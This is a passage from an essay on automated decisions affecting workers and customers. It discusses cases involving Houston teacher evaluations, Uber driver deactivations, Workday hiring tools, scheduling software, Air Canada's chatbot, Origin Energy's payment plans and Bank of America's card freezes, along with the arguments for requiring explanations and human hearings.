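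The case never went to trial, so no court made a final ruling on whether Houston had violated anyone's rights. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. In October 2017 it settled, agreeing to stop using the method and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports.

### Uber's fraud flags and its reviewers

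Uber's software applied dozens of rules to drivers' data to find signs of fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, the company said a risk team then reviewed flagged cases under internal protocols that required it to consider facts beyond those the software supplied. Two employees on the team had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

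Four drivers who had lost their accounts sued Uber in Amsterdam. ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm* reports that they denied committing fraud, and that their union said Uber had never shown them its evidence or let them appeal. The law firm De Clercq explains that in March 2021 the district court accepted Uber's description of its reviews and ruled against the drivers.

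A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers in a separate case. This was a default judgment, so it reveals little about how Uber's reviews worked. But the case shows that an unproved accusation can affect more than a driver's job. After Uber told London's transport regulator that it had dismissed one of the six, the regulator revoked his licence. A London court ordered the regulator to give it back, according to *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

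The first four drivers appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of three of them. The court found that Uber had failed to show that its reviewers' work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. It therefore treated the dismissals as fully automated decisions, which European data-protection law restricts, although it did not find that the reviewers were fictitious.

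Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had given the three drivers a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* places the risk team in Kraków and adds that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had blocked a driver and then spoken to them before deciding whether to close the account.

The fourth driver lost. Uber had told this driver what conduct led to the decision, and nobody disputed that it had held an interview before closing the account. The court therefore found real human involvement plausible enough. It also rejected the driver's claim that Uber had wrongly refused a request for information.

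An interview is better evidence than two signatures that a driver was heard, but it does not prove that the driver could have changed the outcome. Uber could have made a stronger case with records showing which flags its reviewers had rejected and why. The court was right to expect such evidence from Uber, because the company knows how its reviewers work and a driver locked out of the app cannot find out. Robodebt instead put the burden of proof on welfare recipients.

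### Trade secrets and continued suspensions

Uber said that explaining its fraud detection would expose trade secrets and help people evade it. The appeal court held that this did not justify refusing the three drivers any meaningful information. Uber's concern has some merit, because if the company announced that it flags detours that add 30% to a fare, dishonest drivers would keep theirs just below that threshold.

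But a driver can often answer an accusation without knowing the threshold. Suppose Karim lost his account over a long detour he took because the police had closed a bridge. He can point to the closure if he knows which trip looked suspicious. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* reports that the appeal court required Uber to disclose somewhat more than this, including the factors behind the decision and their general weight.

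Six months later, two of the drivers still had no such explanation. Uber had sent them more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already found inadequate, but nothing about the automated part. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The judge said Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. Uber maintained that "very specific circumstances" had led to the flags and that people had reviewed the decisions, according to Personnel Today.

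The Dutch data-protection authority later examined cases with even less human involvement, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824.99 million. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human involvement when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. The cases date from 2018 to 2022.

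Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure is relevant to the size of the fine, but it leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, and deactivation still put each of the 126 drivers' livelihoods at risk.

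There is a case for suspending a driver before hearing them if a fraud may be under way, since passengers lose money while Uber investigates. That case depends on a quick hearing, because a two-hour suspension may cost Karim one fare but a two-week suspension may cost him his rent.

### The argument from explanation

The two cases support an argument that people who lose their livelihoods are owed reasons they can use. They may want to correct an error, do better in future, or contest the rule itself, and each requires different information.

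| What the person wants to do | What Carmen needs to know | What Karim needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Her pupils' results and how SAS calculated her score | Which trip looked suspicious |
| Improve | What to change in her lessons | How to take a necessary detour without appearing to cheat |
| Contest the rule | Why the district trusts these scores enough to dismiss people | Why Uber treats a long detour as a sign of fraud |

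SAS's code would help Carmen with the first of these aims but hardly at all with the other two. If a principal tells her that she moves on before the slower pupils have finished, she has something to work on, even though the remark is far less precise than a score of −2.1. After the settlement, Santos likewise asked for an evaluation system that gives teachers good feedback.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron developed the case for requiring government to explain automated decisions. American law traditionally distinguishes decisions about individuals, which call for notice and a hearing, from general rules, which call for public participation. Citron argued that software blurs this distinction. A programmer can accidentally change a policy when translating it into code, and the software then applies the changed policy to everyone without either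 safeguard. She proposed that systems record the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain how much they relied on the computer.

In Houston, SAS would have had to provide such a record. The record would have helped other teachers besides the one who asked for it, because a fault in the code might affect hundreds of scores.

Citron's legal argument concerns public bodies, and the constitutional guarantee that protected Houston's teachers does not generally bind private employers. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a moral argument that also covers companies. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), she bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. Without an explanation, Karim can neither show that Uber was wrong about him nor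 plan around its rules. He doesn't know whether to photograph road closures, refuse long trips or look for other work.

An argument this broad also condemns a manager who dismisses someone without giving a reason, which American law often permits. Some readers will therefore think it too broad, but the fact that such dismissals are legal seems a weak objection to the moral claim. An employer can usually explain a dismissal with little effort, and a worker who never learns the reason may have the same problem in the next job.

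### Managers who invent reasons

A more serious objection is that human managers also give poor reasons, and sometimes false ones. A principal who dislikes Carmen can write that she has trouble controlling her class. People may not even know their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none volunteered its position as the reason. If managers are like these shoppers, their explanations may have little to do with how they made their decisions.

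Defenders of human decisions can reply that a manager can be questioned. Texas law gave teachers facing dismissal the right to cross-examine every adverse witness. Carmen's lawyer could ask the principal when the class got out of control, who else saw it, and what happened to a colleague with a noisier class. Those questions might expose a false reason. Houston's teachers could not get answers to equivalent questions about their scores, because the district did not know how SAS had calculated them and SAS would not say.

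This reply works only where someone has to answer questions about the decision. Uber's reviewers were human, but the three drivers who won their appeal had no more chance to question them than to question the software. Many employees who lose their jobs never get a hearing either, so a reason invented by their manager goes unchallenged.

Some questions about a decision can also be answered better when software made it than when a manager did. Tom, the hotel porter, could ask what his score would have been if the software had counted the eleven weeks he was injured as time worked, and the hotel chain could rerun the calculation and tell him exactly. Judith could only guess what she would have done if he had never broken his wrist, and her guess might be as unreliable as the shoppers' explanations.

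An open formula can therefore be easier to check for errors than a manager's judgement. But Tom cannot learn by running it again why the chain counts absences at all, or whether it should make an exception for him. He needs a person who can defend the rule and has the power to depart from it. The argument from explanation rules out secret scores and unreachable reviewers, but software could still recommend a dismissal, or even decide first, if such a person hears the worker before the dismissal takes effect.

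### Layoffs at Meta

Recent disputes over layoffs raise the same questions, although it is often unclear how much the software decided. In July 2026, 26 anonymous Meta employees, all of whom had taken legally protected leave, sued the company over job cuts. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* and The Irish Times' *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (2026) report both sides.

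| What Meta or its chief executive has said | What the employees allege |
|---|---|
| Meta would cut about 10% of its staff, starting in May 2026 | AI systems scored and ranked employees and selected people for the list |
| Meta monitored employees' computer activity to train its AI | Meta also used monitoring data to choose whom to lay off |
| People made the decisions, not AI | Managers who knew the work did not choose the names |

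The employees say the systems used measures such as recorded activity, performance ratings and use of AI tools, which employees can't build up while on leave. One of them, an engineer, says he got a lower rating because he took time off for an injury. If that is true, Meta made the same mistake as the software that scored Tom. Meta says the claims have no merit.

The 26 accounts cannot show by themselves that Meta singled out people on leave. If 5% of all employees had recently taken leave, about 400 of the 8,000 people laid off would have been among them even if Meta had chosen at random. Showing a pattern would require comparing how often Meta selected people who had taken leave with how often it selected similar colleagues who had not.

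One employee's account makes it less clear that software was to blame. He says his manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected. The manager may have known how the scores worked, or may just have been threatening him, in which case the manager was at fault. Meta says people made the decisions, but someone may have approved a ranked list without asking how it treated leave. To settle either question, the employees would need to see how Meta ranked them and what its managers changed.

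According to IBTimes UK's *'AI Decided Who Got Fired'* (2026), Meta's contracts send workplace disputes to individual private arbitration, so the employees asked the court only to stop the layoffs in the meantime. If an arbitrator finds that the ranking penalised leave, colleagues who lost their jobs for the same reason may never find out.

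## Hiring and shift scheduling by software

Carmen and Karim knew that someone had judged them, even if they could not find out how. A rejected job applicant may not even know that, because software can rank an application so low that nobody reads it. Many employers also use software to set their employees' hours. Each of these decisions may be small, but a person can receive dozens a year, and the effects add up.

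### How screening tools sort applicants

Suppose Nadia, a bookkeeper, applies for a job at a furniture company that receives 400 applications. A typical screening tool works in four steps.

1. It rejects anyone who fails a fixed requirement, such as a permit to work in the country.
2. It picks out skills, job titles and dates from the remaining applications.
3. It compares these with the job advertisement, or with the records of people the company hired in the past.
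4. It gives each applicant a grade or rank, which the recruiter sees.

Workday, an American personnel software company, offers a tool called Candidate Skills Match that compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advertisement. It grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

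If the furniture company's recruiter has time to read 40 applications and the tool ranks Nadia 60th, she fails without anyone having rejected her. Officially the tool only recommends, but its ranking eliminates everyone below 40th place. The recruiter could override it by reading further down the list, but the company bought the tool to avoid that work.

Nadia may be ranked 60th for a poor reason. A tool that matches words could miss that "paid suppliers' invoices" on her CV means the same as "accounts payable" in the advertisement. A tool trained on past hiring decisions treats the people the company chose as a proxy for people who would do the job well. If the company rarely hired anyone over 50, the tool may mark down signs of age, such as an early graduation year, although nobody programmed it to. The recruiter is unlikely to notice either mistake, because she never meets the people the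 tool ranked too low.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor's liability

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its software and has gotten none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection in less than an hour. His surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

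Workday replied that it only sells software, while the discrimination laws in question govern employers and employment agencies. The federal judge, Rita Lin, let the case go ahead because those laws define an employer to include the employer's agents. Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional tasks to it, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the vendor uses software or people reading CVs. By contrast, if an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's vendor is not an agent, because its product plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

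In Lin's example of what could happen if vendors could not be agents, a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who use it don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and the vendor could not be held liable. Treating the vendor as an agent closes this gap without requiring a human to make each decision. It also puts pressure on the party best placed to test the tool, since a vendor can compare results across many employers, but it does not give Nadia an explanation or a hearing.

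Lin has not found that Workday was anyone's agent, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary certification to a group claim by applicants aged 40 and over. This only allowed other applicants to receive notice of the case and choose to join it, which more than 15,000 have done, and was not a finding of discrimination. Lin considered their claims similar enough because they all raise the question of whether Workday's AI recommendations disadvantage older people. Members can seek an order against the practice without showing that they would have got a job, because they allege that they had to compete on unequal terms.

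Workday has lost most of the later preliminary disputes. In March 2026 Lin ruled that the federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she allowed claims under California law, which would make Workday liable for its own conduct whatever its customers had done, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also let one applicant argue that the tools can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave. Tom, the hotel porter, could face the same problem in his next job search.

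### What the statistics can show

In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. They argued that the case was too expensive and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Their experts report rejection disparities of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*).

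Like Carmen's index, those figures do not measure the size of a gap. If two groups each sent 500,000 applications and about 80% failed, a gap of only 1.4 percentage points between their failure rates would amount to 18 standard deviations. Even a large gap would not show that the tool caused it, because the groups may have applied for different jobs.

The applicants also point to rejections that arrived very quickly, often at night or at weekends. A rejection within minutes suggests that nobody read the application. But a fixed rule set by the employer, such as a required licence, could also have produced it. Lin's order excludes people whom the software screened only by criteria the employer chose.

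On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the new classes and asked Lin to dissolve the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its arguments. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed tools, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, for lack of data, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It adds that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and at nearly 500 that had not.

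That last comparison would be stronger if it covered all applicants, since people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections. A better test would compare how often an employer rejected older and younger applicants before and after it started using a tool. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its tools ever scored most of the 15,000. If so, many of them may have no claim. But it also means that more than three years into the lawsuit, they still don't know whether software graded their applications, which makes the result very hard to contest.

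### One tool, many employers

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman raise an objection that would apply even to a hiring tool with no bias against any protected group. They argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not usually a serious moral wrong. An applicant rejected because of the font on her CV can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data, an arbitrary feature like this can shut her out of a large part of the job market.

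Sharing can make a large difference. Suppose a million qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them.

| | Ten independent decisions | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 3 million | 3 million |
| People rejected by all ten | About 6 | 300,000 |
| People rejected by none | About 28,000 | 700,000 |

If ten employers decide independently and each has a 30% chance of rejecting Nadia, the chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If they share one tool and it rejects her, all ten do. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference by checking its own.

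Employers' decisions are never fully independent, because they all read the same CV. Suppose half the applicants have unusual careers and a 50% chance of being wrongly rejected by each of ten employers, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average risk at each employer is 30%, but about 490 applicants in a million are wrongly rejected by all ten, roughly 80 times as many as if everyone faced a 30% risk, even with no software involved. Widespread prejudice among human recruiters has the same effect and can be far worse.

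Employers also rarely share a whole screening process, because they buy from different vendors, set different requirements and read different numbers of applications. If five of Nadia's ten employers shared a tool and the other five decided independently, her chance of failing at all ten would be about 7 in 10,000. By Workday's count, fewer than one in five of the employers in the applicants' statements had switched on a disputed tool. But tools from separate vendors may make similar mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found in tests on standard datasets that models that shared training data tended to fail the same individuals.

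Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness, so that the same people do not lose every time. Of the 40 applications it reads, the furniture company could choose four at random from qualified applicants ranked lower. It would lose a little time on weaker candidates, but it would also learn whether the tool was missing good ones. Human decisions would help only if each recruiter judged applications independently. One recruitment agency working for all ten employers could shut Nadia out just as thoroughly, so the objection is to concentrated power over hiring, whether people or software exercise it.

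### An experiment with AI interviews

Software can also give applicants a better chance to show what they can do. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) report an experiment with 70,000 applicants, mainly for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and a standardised test, and made every hiring decision.

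The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days than human interviews with the same number of applicants. Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to give worse results. More applicants got suitable work, but those who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as those who started after a human one, since starts and retention rose by nearly the same amount.

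The transcripts suggest this was because the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the job. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, and 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI. Convenience may explain part of that preference, but it is still evidence against the assumption that applicants always feel slighted when a machine questions them.

People still made the hiring decisions in the experiment, so it does not test outsourcing them. The software informed those decisions, in the sense used in the hotel example, and this use fits even the strict version of the argument. The experiment shows that software can improve a human decision by improving the evidence for it. The results come from routine jobs and cover only the first month of work, so they may not hold for jobs such as head teacher.

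### Language models that read applications

When language models grade applications, the results depend heavily on the model and the set-up. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put different names on otherwise identical CVs. The models they tested favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings*, added realistic details such as a company's description of its culture and found the opposite. The models they tested favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

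An employer therefore cannot use tests of a different model to conclude that a tool is fair, or even to predict which way it will err. A small change in the instructions may also affect the tool's results, so a vendor's general assurance is little evidence of how the furniture company's own version treats Nadia.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a newer kind of bias, unrelated to protected groups, in which language models tend to select CVs they wrote over others. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. This resembles Creel and Hellman's font example because the feature is arbitrary and several employers may use the same model, so Nadia could be rejected by all of them if she writes her own CV.

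Human review may not correct such preferences. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without them, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and had no real vacancy to fill, but their behaviour resembles that of the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions with the image in front of them. Workday says that its customers "maintain full control" of hiring, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, but the experiment suggests that a recruiter with formal control can still reproduce a tool's bias.

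### Shifts that follow demand

Scheduling software can determine how much workers earn each week by setting their hours. In a shop, it typically forecasts the number of customers in each half-hour from past sales, the season and planned promotions. It converts the forecast into a number of staff, then looks for the cheapest set of shifts that provides them and allows for legally required breaks and the hours when people can work. Managers add or cut hours as the forecast changes.

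Suppose Priya, a cashier, earns $15 an hour and expects to work 30 hours next week, for $450. Rain keeps customers away on three afternoons, and the manager sends her home two hours early each time. She loses $90, a fifth of her pay, although she has already paid for childcare. If she had stayed, the chain would have paid her that $90 for hours with little to do. The scheduling software has moved the cost of a slow afternoon from the chain to Priya. The chain can bear it more easily, because a quiet day in one shop may coincide with a busy one in another, while Priya has only one wage.

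Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett (2019) surveyed about 28,000 hourly workers at 80 large American retail and food companies for *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being*. Workers with unstable schedules reported more distress, worse sleep and less happiness. These outcomes were much more strongly associated with unstable schedules than with low wages. Conflict between work and family accounted for more of the link with unstable schedules than money worries. A survey cannot rule out that people who were already struggling ended up in the least stable jobs, so an experiment is better evidence of cause.

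### The Gap experiment

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert, Kesavan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run with the clothing retailer Gap at 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas. All the stores were to give staff two weeks' notice of their schedules and stop using on-call shifts, for which workers keep time free without knowing whether they will work. The researchers then randomly chose 19 stores to also make shift times more regular, offer a core group of staff more dependable hours, add staff at busy times and give workers an app for swapping shifts.

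Median sales rose by 7% in these stores. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis, estimates that sales rose by 3.3% and that the stores used 1.8% less labour, so productivity rose by 5.1%. Workers also reported better sleep. The experiment involved one retailer, and it changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. But it undermines the assumption that stable hours must cost a shop money.

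The researchers also found that head office caused much of the instability. It changed promotions at short notice, sent inaccurate information about deliveries and arranged executive visits, and store managers rearranged shifts to cope. Better forecasts of customer demand would not have prevented any of this.

### The goal and the person who sets it

The Gap experiment changed what managers were trying to achieve rather than replacing software with human schedulers, and one of its remedies was an app. If Priya's manager scheduled by hand under the same weekly wage budget, he would probably still send her home on rainy afternoons, so requiring a human to draw up the schedule would do little for her.

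Giving the software a different goal could help Priya even if it still drew up the schedule. Suppose the chain set its software to count every hour cut at short notice as a cost of $20. Sending Priya home saves $15 an hour, so the software would keep her at work. Laws in some American cities, including Seattle, create a similar incentive by making large employers pay extra for late changes.

This is a serious problem for the strict version of the argument against outsourcing, which concerns who makes each decision. Software still matters because it lets managers pursue some goals that would be impractical by hand. Few managers could recalculate the cheapest shifts for 50 people every half-hour. Software also makes the goal easier to hide. A manager who tells Priya that "the system" cut her hours resembles Moor's company spokesman, who blamed a computer for layoffs that people had ordered.

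Priya still needs a manager who can make exceptions, for example when her child is ill. But a manager under pressure to meet a wage budget has little freedom to make them, as naviHealth's case managers found when they had targets to meet. A manager with a lot of freedom may give the best hours to his friends. Letting managers use their judgment works better for Priya if the chain also limits how much her hours can change and shows her how it allocates them.

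The modest version of the argument is also inadequate. Priya's manager and Nadia's recruiter can correct individual cases, as the tribunals did when they cancelled Robodebt debts, but they cannot change the wage budget or the decision to rank applicants by their resemblance to past staff. The executives who made those choices can change them, so they should have to explain those choices to the people affected and hear their objections. For Priya, that could mean a union that negotiates the budget and the notice period before the software schedules any shifts. Nadia has no such body to represent her because she does not work there yet.

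## Customer service: the Air Canada chatbot and customers in difficulty

Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong instructions for claiming a reduced fare, and the airline, like Moor's company spokesman, came close to blaming the software. The passenger took the airline to a tribunal and won. People who are ill, grieving or short of money have a harder time getting redress when software applies a company's rules to them exactly as written.

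### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns two flights that Jake Moffatt booked after their grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the site that ruled out reductions after travel.

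Moffatt also phoned the airline that day. An employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee explained when to apply. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but Air Canada still did not refund the difference.

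Air Canada told the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline's actual argument was broader, since it would also have excused wrong advice from an employee.

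Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly given wrong information, and that they had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but it did not explain why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot.

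Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The damages were C$20 too low because Rivers made two C$10 errors. He added up the two fares wrongly, replacing Moffatt's correct figure, and he miscalculated what the trip should have cost. Human decision-makers make errors too, but Rivers published every figure he used, so anyone can find his, whereas Houston's teachers could not check their scores that way.

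### Why the case is clear, and how far it reaches

The principle is easy to see in this case because little else was in dispute. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the airline's website contradicted it. Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot had produced the answer, and Air Canada never told him what kind of program it was. He also did not need to blame an employee, since a company can be liable even if no individual deserves blame.

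The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, so no court has to follow it. The tribunal hears small claims only up to C$5,000, according to Lerners LLP's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools.

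Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy. A company that produced a clear contract term, or evidence that it had tested its chatbot carefully, might do better. If the chatbot also warned customers to check every answer with staff, a later tribunal would have to decide whether they could still reasonably rely on what it told them.

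The case also covers only wrong information. If the chatbot had stated the policy correctly, Moffatt would have had no such claim, even if it is harsh to refuse a discount to someone who booked a flight on the day of a death and asked for it a few days later.

### Customers whose trouble has no field

A billing system records amounts, dates and messages. It can take account of an illness or a death only if it has a field for that information and someone has filled it in. These invented cases show what can happen otherwise.

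| What has happened | What the system records | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Omar has been in hospital for three weeks | An unpaid bill and two unanswered texts | Passes the debt to a collector |
| Ines's husband, who held the account, has died | A refund request from someone who is not the account holder | Refuses the refund |
| Paul is deaf and cannot use the company's phone line | No call before the deadline | Closes the account |
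| Denise's employer has cut her shifts | A payment of A$60 towards an A$80 instalment | Cancels her payment plan |

Each rule makes sense for most customers. For example, a company should not send Ines's husband's money to any stranger who asks for it. But an employee who heard her story could ask for a death certificate, while the software has only the mismatched name.

Even if a system had a field for every kind of trouble, the information would still have to be entered. In December 2024 the Federal Court of Australia ordered the electricity and gas supplier Origin to pay A$12 million for more than 5,000 breaches of the rules on life-support equipment. According to the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), these included failing to register customers after learning that someone in their home depended on such equipment. Mistakes with small sums can also persist when the people losing money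 are poor. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v AGL Retail Energy Limited (Relief Hearing)* (2024) found that another supplier had kept money deducted from the welfare payments of former customers who no longer owed it anything.

### Origin's automatic payment plans

An earlier case against Origin shows how automated rules can harm customers like Denise. Australian energy law required Origin to have a policy for customers in hardship and to consider what each of them could afford before setting up a payment plan. Between January 2018 and October 2021, Origin left parts of this work to software. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v Origin Energy Electricity Ltd* (2022) describes three routines.

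| What set off the routine | What Origin's system did | Customers affected | Later disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer used more energy, and the instalment needed a small increase | Sent a text, waited three days for a call, then started a new plan at the higher amount | 4,183 | None reported |
| The customer had paid less than 90% of an instalment four working days after it was due | Cancelled the plan and, if this was the first time in 12 months, started another on the same terms | 87,506 | 43 |
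| The instalment needed a large increase, and Origin could not reach the customer by phone | Sent a letter or email, waited ten days, then cancelled the plan, even if the customer was still paying | 11,959 | 23 |

The second routine did the most to undermine the law. Denise paid A$60 of her A$80 instalment, or 75%, so the software would cancel her plan and start another at the same A$80. The law generally barred a company from disconnecting a customer in hardship unless it had offered two payment plans in the previous 12 months. The automatic second plan would therefore bring Denise closer to disconnection, although nobody had asked her what she could afford.

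The software compared energy use with payments, sent messages, and cancelled and created plans. People at Origin decided how much an instalment could rise automatically, how long to wait for a reply, and that silence would count as agreement to a higher instalment. The written hardship policy, which the AER had approved, was more lenient than the software's rules. For most plans, it did not mention that Origin could remove customers who failed to respond to a review. Citron had warned that programmers can change a policy when they turn it into code, and this seems to be an example.

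Justice Moshinsky found it "surprising and troubling" that the system had broken Origin's own policy. He asked for more evidence before approving the penalty that Origin and the AER had already agreed on. Jonathan Briskin, the executive who ran Origin's retail business, then explained in a sworn statement how the errors had arisen. He said he had believed the system was lawful but now accepted that Origin had given too little attention to its obligations. The company also undertook to pay A$800 to each customer it had disconnected after using the routines, and to cancel their energy debts. An identifiable person explained what had gone wrong and the company offered some redress, but only after the regulator had sued.

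The penalty was A$17 million, the largest under the national energy retail law at the time. Origin's corporate group took in about that much every ten hours. Part of the penalty concerned 18 individual customers, and some of the wrongs done to them had causes other than the three routines. For instance, Origin had failed to tell six of them that it had a hardship policy.

The 66 disconnections amount to fewer than one in a thousand of the customers affected, and some of the people disconnected might have lost their supply anyway. More people were probably harmed by paying instalments they could not afford and going without other things. The court recognised this danger, but no figure exists for how many people it affected.

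The AER first learned of the problem from the energy ombudsmen in New South Wales and South Australia, who handle customers' complaints. *Origin Energy fined $17 million*, by the New South Wales ombudsman (EWON), traces the case to a relatively small number of complaints. Unlike the tribunals in the Robodebt cases, the ombudsmen looked for a pattern and took it to a regulator that could stop the routines, but by then they had run for more than three years.

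### A frozen card and nobody to call

Customers can sometimes get a bad automatic decision reversed if they reach someone with the power to change it. Bank of America made that very difficult for people who had just lost their jobs. In 2020 it issued the cards on which 12 American states paid unemployment benefits. When a cardholder reported an unauthorised payment, the bank's investigation could include comparing the location with the cardholder's address, checking cash-machine footage and calling the cardholder.

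Reports surged that summer. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, the bank began running them through a filter on 28 September that checked for three warning signs. The software rejected any report that showed at least one sign, and for most of the next six months the bank also froze the card. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

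People with frozen cards went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. Those in California generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment agency to regain access. The agency had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 each, and in August 2020 it answered and resolved 1% of calls. The bank met the agency dozens of times that summer but did not mention the filter before using it.

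Until March 2021, the bank would override the software only for cardholders whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. For everyone else in California, the software's decision was close to final. A company can produce the same result without a policy against exceptions if its phone menu never connects customers to someone who can make one.

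The bank did have a fraud problem. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* mentions people who filed false claims to get extra money. Freezing a suspicious card for a day may be reasonable, just as Uber may need to suspend a driver at once. But the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would catch honest people. In an internal presentation in September 2020, it acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of accounts, which the volume made "unmanageable". From 18 March 2021 it let cardholders prove their identity directly to the bank, which suggests that it could have offered them a quicker way to lift the freeze from the start. The order bars the bank from rejecting a report or freezing one of these cards solely because of an automated filter.

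### What automation can do for these customers

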